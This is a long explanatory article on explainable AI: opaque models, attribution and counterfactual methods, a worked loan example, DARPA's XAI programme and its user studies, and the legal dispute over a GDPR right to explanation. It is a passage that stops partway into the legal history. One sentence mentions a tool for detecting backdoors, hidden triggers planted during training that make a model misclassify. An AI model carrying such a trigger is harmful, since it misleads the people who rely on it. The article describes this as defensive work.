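# DARPA's explainable AI programme, the right to explanation, and what counts as an adequate explanation of a model's decision

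## Opaque models and the kinds of explanation people ask for

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to make the results of AI systems understandable to people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial component for explaining its advice. The need for explanation became more pressing once banks, hospitals and courts began to rely on models that learn from data, because often even the builders of such a model can't follow how it reaches a result. Since about 2016 the demand has come from several groups. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme to help users work with AI. Lawyers argued over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to explanation, while philosophers and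 computer scientists asked what the demand for explanation means. These groups disagree about what makes an explanation good, partly because "explain this decision" can mean several different things.

### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To build one for lending, a bank gathers records of past borrowers (their incomes, their debts, how long they had lived at one address) and the outcome of each loan. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the function's output closer to the known outcomes. When the bank enters a new applicant's details, the finished model produces a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment.

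To turn that score into a decision, someone at the bank has to choose a threshold, and the system accepts the applicants who reach it and refuses the rest. There may be other steps between the score and the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a lender that accepts someone with a fairly high probability of default because the interest rate is high enough to make the loan worthwhile. Two banks could use the same model and treat the same applicant differently, so explaining the score alone leaves out part of the reason for a refusal.

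Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The reason for a refusal does not settle whether the applicant would have repaid. A model can predict repayment well from a stand-in, say length of residence, that does not itself affect repayment. A correct account of the system's decision may then explain the applicant's creditworthiness poorly.

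A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. *Data over dialogue* (2025) repeats Jenna Burrell's finer division: the owner may conceal the model, the reader may lack the technical knowledge, or the mathematics may not match the way people reason. A court can order disclosure and a bank can hire an expert, but even an expert with full access still faces the mismatch with human reasoning.

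The mismatch arises from how people build these models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. What it learns is spread across a neural network, a function made of many small connected units called neurons, and a single neuron need not represent anything we have a name for. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, and the most advanced current models have millions. Anyone with access to a model can print out every weight and still not understand what it has learned.

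Companies can also use a model's complexity as an excuse for withholding information. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that commentators often overstate technical opacity. Even when a model is hard to interpret, a company can disclose what data it used to train the model, which design choices it made and how the model's errors are distributed across social groups. If the company discloses none of this, it is deliberately keeping the model opaque.

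### Who is asking, and about what

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) lists five groups who want explanations, which for most purposes reduce to three. The first is users who rely on the system, such as a doctor with a diagnostic tool. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to check this list and accept or reject the prediction.

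The person affected by a decision is in a weaker position. A refused loan applicant did not choose the system and probably knows nothing about machine learning, but may want to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what to do next. Developers inspect the system itself to find faults, and regulators inspect it to check that it complies with the law. Both have the time and training to use detail that would overwhelm an applicant.

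For some years the developers were the best served. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a 2019 interview study of organisations that use these methods, found that *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019)

 was mostly an aid for engineers and data scientists. They used explanations of single predictions to audit models before release, and few explanations reached end users or the people affected.

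A request can also concern one decision or the whole model. A local explanation accounts for a single result, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The applicant needs a local explanation, and a regulator who suspects discrimination needs a global one. Neither converts easily into the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters greatly across the model may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

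Still, explaining a single prediction can expose a general fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training. The explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a fault the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

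### The methods

Inherently interpretable models, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a weighted sum with a handful of terms, are simple or structured enough that people can read their reasoning directly, so they need no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Size matters as much as type. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Opaque models tend to be more accurate in many tasks, though Liao and Varshney note that simple ones can come close when the data are well structured and the features meaningful.

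People usually explain an opaque model post hoc, using a separate method that runs after training and does not change the model. By far the most common kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the result.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case being explained and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum approximates the model's behaviour near this one case and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

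SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each addition moves the prediction. Because the movement can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. In symbols, the share of feature i is

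φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The shares add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software takes a sample, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case can name different features as important.

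A saliency map applies the same idea to images. It is typically a highlighted picture showing how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Many such explanations are true of any decision, and Wachter and colleagues prefer those that change the facts as little as possible. The bank can produce them by varying the model's inputs and observing the output, without revealing the model.

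Other researchers analyse the network's internals, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They look for components that correspond to concepts and trace how these components combine to produce an output. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the AI company Anthropic found that, as its model Claude completed a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes were already present in the network at the break between the lines. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

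In 2023 the researcher Nick Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, with the help of AI tools, Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this guarantees a complete picture, since neurons may act quite differently in combination.

### One refused loan, explained two ways

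Suppose a bank uses a model that anyone can read, with money in thousands:

score = 2 × income + 5 × years at address − 3 × debt

The pass mark is 40. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one year at the current address scores 60 + 5 − 36 = 29, and the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant scores 66.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution against the average | Value that would reach 40 on its own |
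|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | −10 | 35.5 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | −12 | about 8.3 |
| Years at address | 1 | 4 | −15 | 3.2 |
| Score | 29 | 66 | −37 | |

Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP calculation is simpler when the model is a weighted sum and the features are independent of one another. Each attribution is then the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Income contributes 2 × (30 − 35) = −10, debt −3 × (12 − 8) = −12, and years at address 5 × (1 − 4) = −15. These add up to −37, the full difference between the average score of 66 and the applicant's score of 29.

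The applicant is 11 points short, and each counterfactual describes a change that would make up the difference. Raising income by 5.5 would be enough, as would about 3.7 less debt or 2.2 more years at the address.

Both explanations are correct, but they emphasise different factors. The attributions rank length of residence first and income last, which describes how this applicant differs from a typical one. That ranking is bad advice for someone who wants the loan soon, because length of residence can't be increased quickly, whereas a pay rise of 5,500 would be enough. Cancelling an attribution also does not necessarily change the decision. Raising income to the average removes the full −10 and brings the score to 39, which is still a refusal.

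The two explanations also depend on different choices by the bank. If the bank lowers the pass mark to 25, the applicant gets the loan, but the attributions stay at −10, −12 and −15 because they describe the score, not the decision. If the bank instead compares the applicant with people who also earn 30, the attribution for income falls to zero, but an extra 5.5 of income would still be enough to get the loan.

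When features interact, the feature with the largest attribution can make no difference to the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no features and a pass mark of 1, whose score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC. A case with all three features scores 22, and SHAP assigns 10 points to C and 6 each to A and B. Without C, the case would score 2 and still pass.

The loan formula is also easy to understand because more income always helps and each attribution depends on one feature alone. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that neither property need hold in a complex model. An applicant who saves more than the counterfactual specified, or who is two years older by the time they have the money, may be refused again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves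 that, for SHAP and similar methods, models with identical attributions can respond in arbitrarily different ways when the inputs change, so people cannot rely on attributions alone to work out what would have changed the result.

Which explanation the bank should give depends on what the explanation is for, and there are three competing tests of whether it is adequate. The first is whether the explanation helps users rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The second is whether it lets the person affected contest the decision and have someone review it. The third is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did, whether or not it convinces anyone.

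## DARPA's explainable AI programme, its goals and its results

DARPA judged an explanation by whether it gave users an accurate understanding of the system, led them to trust it appropriately, and helped them do their work better. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can give their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. David Gunning managed the programme and David Aha led its evaluation.

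### Explanations for people who have to work with the system

DARPA intended the explanations for people who act on a system's output. For example, an intelligence analyst has to decide whether a system's recommendation to investigate some activity is a false alarm. An operator who has sent an autonomous vehicle on one mission has to decide whether to trust it with the next. The next mission will differ from the last, so the operator needs to know more than why the vehicle acted as it did. An explanation therefore has to give users a mental model of the system, an understanding of how it works that is good enough to predict what it will do.

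DARPA expressed the needs of such users as six questions to the system. Two concern a single result: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Three concern its general reliability: "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The last, which DARPA treated as optional, is "How do I correct an error?" All six are useful to someone who works with the same system every day, but most are of little use to a loan applicant who wants to challenge one refusal.

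The best argument for this view comes from the history of the field. Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logic and could print out every step. Gunning and Aha observe that these traces still didn't give users what they needed, since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. If a true and complete record can fail to help its reader understand, then truth alone does not make an explanation adequate, and the only way to find out whether an explanation works is to test it on people. Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but hold that researchers have to run psychological experiments instead.

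Users may like an explanation that misleads them. DARPA addresses this by making "appropriate" trust the goal. By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a system when the system is wrong, even if they like the explanation.

### The plan of 2016

DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016, under the reference DARPA-BAA-16-53. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team of psychologists. DARPA chose 11 development teams, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30.

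The programme assumed that more accurate models tend to be less explainable, and Gunning illustrated this with a chart of predictive accuracy against explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, appears as the most accurate and least explainable method. Decision trees appear as the least accurate and most explainable, with other techniques in between. DARPA labelled the chart "notional", so the positions are illustrative and not based on measurements. Critics dispute that the trade-off holds in general, but it gave the programme its technical aim of making models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

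DARPA backed three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant modifying neural networks to learn features people can understand, or training a second network to explain the first, much as existing networks captioned images. "Interpretable models" meant using models whose structure is easier to read, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model from the outside to infer a simpler approximation of it, as LIME does.

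Each team worked on one or both of two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system classifies events in images, video or text and an analyst decides which of its findings to pursue. In autonomy, an agent such as a simulated drone learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward for good results, and an operator decides which tasks to give it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page says that the agency picked this pair because it joins two important kinds of machine learning to two military needs. Gunning and Aha describe what the teams set out to build:

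| Lead organisation | Problem area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Neural networks that justify their results in words and pictures |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a model to find what causes its behaviour, presented as a narrative |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Diagrams of parts, causes and goals, explained in dialogue |
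| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Visual explanations for people deciding whether to accept an agent |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | A common vocabulary for a simulated drone and its users |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Reinforcement learning that people can follow, including which training data led to a choice |
| SRI International | Analytics | Answers about images and video, shown with the visual evidence |
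| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Labels that tie individual neurons to concepts such as "wheel" |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models that users can inspect and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Analytics | Simple models that imitate complex ones |
| Rutgers University | Analytics | Training examples chosen to teach users what the model has inferred |

A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed the literature, collected cases in which people give or receive explanations of complex systems, and advised the developers on how to measure success. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

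### How the evaluation worked

For the first phase, the laboratory and IHMC wrote a template for the developers' experiments. A team chose a test problem, trained its explainable model on it and measured the model's performance. The team then added its explanation interface and asked people to carry out a task with the complete system.

The template called for four conditions. In the first, people used the system with an explanation for every decision. In the second, they used the same system without explanations, which isolates the effect of explaining because the model stays the same. The third gave them only part of each explanation, to find out which parts help. In the fourth, the control condition, they used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. If people do better with this system than with the explainable one, the explanations have not made up for any accuracy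 the explainable model lost.

The framework had five kinds of outcome. Satisfaction is the user's own rating of how clear and useful the explanation is. Evaluators assess the user's mental model by testing whether users understand single decisions and the system as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene. Task performance is the quality of the user's decisions. Trust assessment covers whether users know when to rely on the system. Correctability, which Gunning's briefing listed as "extra credit", covers whether users can identify and correct the system's errors.

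IHMC linked most of these outcomes in a sequence in which an explanation revises the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and appropriate trust replaces the user's initial trust or mistrust. Any of these steps can fail, so a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that users perform better.

The five outcomes do not include a direct check that the explanation is faithful to the model. The prediction test partly checks this, since someone who believes a false account of a system should often predict its behaviour badly. But a false account can also lead to good predictions. For example, "it attacks the weakest enemy" may fit most of a game-playing agent's moves even if the agent computes something quite different.

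Mental models are also hard to measure. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking them whether they understand is not enough. Researchers can compare a user's diagram of the system with an expert's, but they also need a quick method with answers that are easy to score.

### A game-playing agent explained to 124 people

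An experiment at Oregon State University shows how much depends on the choice of measure. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and built a simple strategy game for them to watch. An agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack one of them each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

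Over 30,000 practice games the agent learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. One number per action tells an observer nothing about the reasons, so the researchers had the agent learn a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

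Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where the sum runs over the reward types c. The interface displayed each Q_c as a bar. Since the agent chooses by adding up exactly these numbers, the bars are faithful to its choice by construction.

The researchers also made saliency maps. Their software changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was friend or enemy, and coloured it more brightly the more the agent's estimate changed. One group of participants saw the reward bars, one saw the saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw it along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

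People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, so a difference this large would turn up about once in 200 such experiments if the explanations had no effect). Neither kind was enough alone, and each brought out different facts about the agent. Only eight participants noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, a fault left over from its random moves in training. All eight had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

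The accuracy of participants' predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved as the session went on. When the agent made certain counter-intuitive choices, every group did worse than random guessing. On three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. One participant without explanations got one such decision right by expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

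The explanations therefore helped people describe the agent in writing but did not reliably help them predict what it would do. Prediction matters more to DARPA's operator, who has to decide where to send the vehicle next. Longer practice might have helped, since participants saw only 14 decisions and had eight minutes for most of them. Although the explanations were faithful, they did not give participants the practical understanding that DARPA wanted.

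### A procedure for using explanations

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the Oregon State group's next attempt. The group suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its world. For a custom game built in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, they made a new agent that predicts the consequences of possible moves and searches through them like a chess program. Its explanation is the search tree, which shows the moves and the predicted outcomes.

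In a comparison with 22 participants, the 11 who saw this tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning. The other 11, whose agent did not look ahead, made 20 such comments. The sample was small and the count does not show whether the comments were correct, but the result was encouraging enough for the research group to keep the new agent.

Participants still had to work out how to use what they saw. The group therefore adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. A facilitator first defines the task and explains the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and user go over what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. Finally, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together. Users must predict each move before they see it, which discourages them from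 passively accepting whatever the agent does.

The group then asked people who knew such games, but had no background in AI, to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, and some also had the review procedure. Those with the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the rest. They also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of the problems they reported were real.

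Because both groups saw the same explanations, the difference came from the procedure. Dodge and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI system is a kind of education, and that researchers who treat an explanation as something to hand over may make little progress. This makes DARPA's test harder to apply, because users who fail to understand a system may have been given a poor explanation, or may have lacked a sensible way of working through it.

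### Brittle agents and false mental models

Some systems have no general pattern of behaviour to explain. Charles River Analytics found this with an agent that played the Atari game Amidar. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent regularly finished most or all of the first level and appeared to dodge its enemies skilfully. They hoped to explain its moves with counterfactuals, for instance that it had turned west because of an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight. But when they varied the situation, the agent's reactions showed no consistent pattern.

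After a long search for errors in their explanation software, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent. They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, but has no idea what to do in a scene the script does not cover.

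The problem went beyond one game, and all the learning algorithms the team tried did worse when the test differed even slightly from the training. After training on 10,000 variants of the game CoinRun, one algorithm handled 90% of new variants, while the type behind the Amidar agent handled 80%.

A faithful explanation of a move by the Amidar agent would be that the agent had learned to make that move on that screen. This would not help a user with the next screen. Trying to explain the agent still helped the developers, because it revealed a weakness that was not apparent from the agent's high score.

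Even for an agent that behaves consistently, an explainer has to choose among many true counterfactuals. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which some flowers died but would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People consider only the gardener's failure relevant. In 2021, ranking counterfactuals automatically by this kind of relevance was still an open problem.

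Charles River's main user study had a more positive result. The team's first version, also in StarCraft II, failed because nobody could explain such a complex agent to a non-expert in an hour. In the simpler final version, a player defends a base with two groups of five marines and can hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers planted faults so that the helper failed in about a third of the attacks. One fault made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

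The explanations improved both the participants' mental models and their scores, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Participants learned when to use the helper and when to leave it switched off. Many also positioned their own units to draw enemies away from the area that triggered a failure. These results were consistent with IHMC's full model, in which explanations improve understanding and better understanding improves performance. But the setting was favourable because the fault was planted and followed a rule that could be stated in one sentence. Faults that a system picks up in training may not follow such a simple rule.

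The team also had trouble getting participants to accept correct explanations. Participants had played StarCraft for 50 to 100 hours and expected the helper to behave like the computer opponents in commercial games. Some gave up on it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. Many spoke of the helper as if it were a person scared of big enemies. As at Oregon State, the explanations worked as part of a lesson. To correct participants' misconceptions, the experimenters led each of them through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play.

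### Radiologists and a diagnostic system

The game studies used volunteers with little at stake. Rutgers University tested its explanations on people closer to the professionals DARPA had in mind. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, worked with a neural network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Their method, Bayesian teaching, treats explanation as a teacher's choice of examples:

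P_T(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P_T(D)

Here Θ is the AI's verdict on an X-ray and D is a small set of images from its training data. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who has seen only D would reach the same verdict, and P_T(D) expresses any prior preference for some sets over others. A set is therefore a good explanation of the AI's verdict if it would lead the learner to that verdict.

A second computer model simulated the learner. The software drew 10,000 random sets of four images, each containing a correct finding of pneumothorax, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. It then chose a set from which the simulated learner would reach the AI's verdict with near certainty. Participants also saw saliency maps of the images.

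Eight people took part, seven radiology residents and one medical student. The researchers selected X-rays so that the AI was wrong on half. In the first part, participants correctly predicted the AI's verdict on an average of 6 out of 8 images. They then saw 16 more images with the AI's verdict and decided for each one whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Folke and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate trust.

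*Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021), a slide presentation by a later manager of the programme, features this study and adds that the radiologists predicted the algorithm's verdicts better than they predicted the condition. The study supports less than this suggests. All participants had explanations throughout, so nobody knows how well they would have predicted the AI without them. The saliency map showed the AI's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where pneumothorax was present, and the AI computes its verdict from these estimates. A doctor who sees a large bright patch can probably guess the verdict without understanding anything else about the system.

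Adding examples, the new element, made no reliable difference to the certifications compared with saliency maps alone. The participants based most of their decisions to certify on their own diagnosis. In 16 of the 25 cases where they wrongly certified the AI, they gave their agreement with it as a reason. How appropriately the doctors trusted the AI may have depended on how well they could read X-rays themselves, in which case the explanations contributed little. However, the study had only eight participants, too few to detect a modest benefit.

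### Accuracy and advice at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley and its partners used explanation methods to correct a classifier's mistakes, one of the programme's successes that did not involve explaining anything to a user. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) starts with an ordinary image classifier and takes its leading candidates, such as three similar species of bird. For each candidate, a saliency method finds the part of the picture that counts most in its favour. A second network, trained on such parts from images that the classifier had got right, then estimates how well this evidence fits the species. In one example, the classifier preferred the yellow-throated vireo, but the second network favoured the correct answer, the yellow-breasted chat.

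With three candidates, the method raised accuracy on birds from 82.3% to 85.0%, on dog breeds from 86.9% to 88.4% and on aircraft from 87.5% to 89.1%. (Turek's slides list 88.3% for dogs and 88.9% for aircraft.) The gain on birds amounts to about 160 more correct answers on a test set of roughly 6,000 images. These results count against a simple reading of DARPA's chart, because a technique from explanation research made a model more accurate. They don't show that explanations help people, because nobody in the experiment received one.

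Carnegie Mellon built a tool that helped developers more directly. It searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training so that the model misclassifies any picture containing them. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors did on their own.

Berkeley also let people advise the system, reversing the usual direction of explanation. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving model that learns from rules such as "if the road is wet, slow down". The model puts what it detects into a sentence, converts the sentence into a command and feeds the command to the part that controls the car. The sentence is therefore one of the causes of the car's behaviour, which need not be true of a commentary that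 a separate network writes afterwards.

According to Turek, advice increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Kim and colleagues tested this with people in a driving simulator and report that a system that takes advice can increase trust. But DARPA's stated aim was appropriate trust, and more trust is good only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. Turek says that advice also made the car safer, which would justify some of the increase. But a safer car would not show that passengers had become better at recognising when to take over.

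### Results across the programme

According to Turek's presentation, the programme's user studies had included 12,700 participants by July 2021. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Turek lists several general findings. Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only deliver them. Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help. They help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting them can make performance worse, and measures of their effectiveness can change over time.

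Turek gives no pooled effect sizes, so readers cannot learn from the list how much explanations help on average, or in what share of the studies they helped at all. The total of 12,700 participants is weaker support for the findings than it seems, because the studies tested different systems on different tasks.

The finding about preference is the weakest evidence of whether explanations are adequate by DARPA's own standard, because people can like an explanation and perform no better with it. Oregon State's participants did worst on some predictions when they had the most explanation. Outside the programme, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) complained that researchers rarely measure how well people and AI perform together on actual decisions.

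The finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong matters most for appropriate trust, because those are the cases where users should overrule the system. Charles River's study directly supports this finding, since participants learned to avoid or work around the helper's failures. Oregon State's review procedure also helped people find real flaws, though the benefit came from the procedure rather than the explanations. The Rutgers study offers little support, because its participants still certified the AI in 39% of the cases where it was wrong.

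### What DARPA gave up, and what came next

The original plan would have made it easier to compare the teams. Under the plan in Gunning's 2016 briefing, the evaluator would design common test problems in the first phase, and every team would demonstrate its system on them in the second. DARPA also asked bidders to think of problems that might grow into an open international competition. Three years later, Gunning and Aha described the second phase as a series of evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator would select. One team's results on a computer game and another's on chest X-rays do not show which approach to explanation is better.

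DARPA also scaled back its goals for the psychology team. The 2016 plan required the team to deliver a computational model of explanation after 24 months. This was to be software that predicted how good and how effective an explanation would be. By 2019 the schedule listed a theoretical model instead. A working computational model would have let designers screen explanations before testing them on people. Without one, they have to run a new study for each combination of system, explanation and kind of user.

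In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers concluded that explainable AI has no universal solution and that how to measure explanations remained an unsolved problem. One reason may be that, as Turek's slides note, developers, people in the field and regulators each need something different from an explanation. The programme's final product was therefore a toolkit, a software library from which others could choose. If the managers are right, DARPA's test can show that an explanation works for certain users on a certain task, but not that it is adequate in general.

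By 2021 Turek was also working on a different way to decide whether to trust an AI system. The second half of the same presentation proposes giving the system hard decisions that have no right answer and measuring how closely its choices match those of trusted human decision-makers. This method does not require the system to explain itself. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called on DARPA to lead a new programme on the interpretability and control of AI systems and their robustness to attack.

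## The dispute over whether the GDPR grants a right to explanation

DARPA could choose the purpose of its explanations, but European lawyers had to work out what the GDPR required, and its wording was unclear. The EU adopted the law in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in its non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean information about how the system works in general or about why it refused a particular person.

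The dispute began in June 2016, when Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR would give people only a limited "right to be informed". Some later defended the right on different grounds, while others doubted that it was worth having.

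### What the GDPR contains

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation uses, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use it. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller. Five provisions are relevant to the bank's obligations to the applicant.

| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes | Binding? |
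|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and envisaged consequences for the person | Yes |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from someone else | The same | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | The same | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | An automated decision rests on a contract or on consent | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision | Yes |
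| Recital 71 | After an automated decision | Similar safeguards, plus "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | No |

Article 22(1) covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives online credit applications and electronic recruitment as examples. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the list in Article 22(3) does not apply.

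A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for its articles. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". An applicant therefore cannot enforce Recital 71 directly, and the dispute is about how much it can add to the articles. Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures" and lists three that the controller must provide "at least". IAPP's *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR* argues that this wording leaves room for an explanation as a further safeguard. Wachter and colleagues answer that the minimum is unambiguous, so the recital has nothing to clarify. They accept that a court could interpret "suitable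 measures" more generously. The words "at least" show that the list is incomplete, but they don't specify what else belongs on it.

### From the 1995 directive to the final text

Most of this language is older than modern machine learning. The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which each member state had to write into national law. Article 12(a) of the directive gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data. Article 15 restricted solely automated decisions, and the only safeguard it named was letting people put their point of view.

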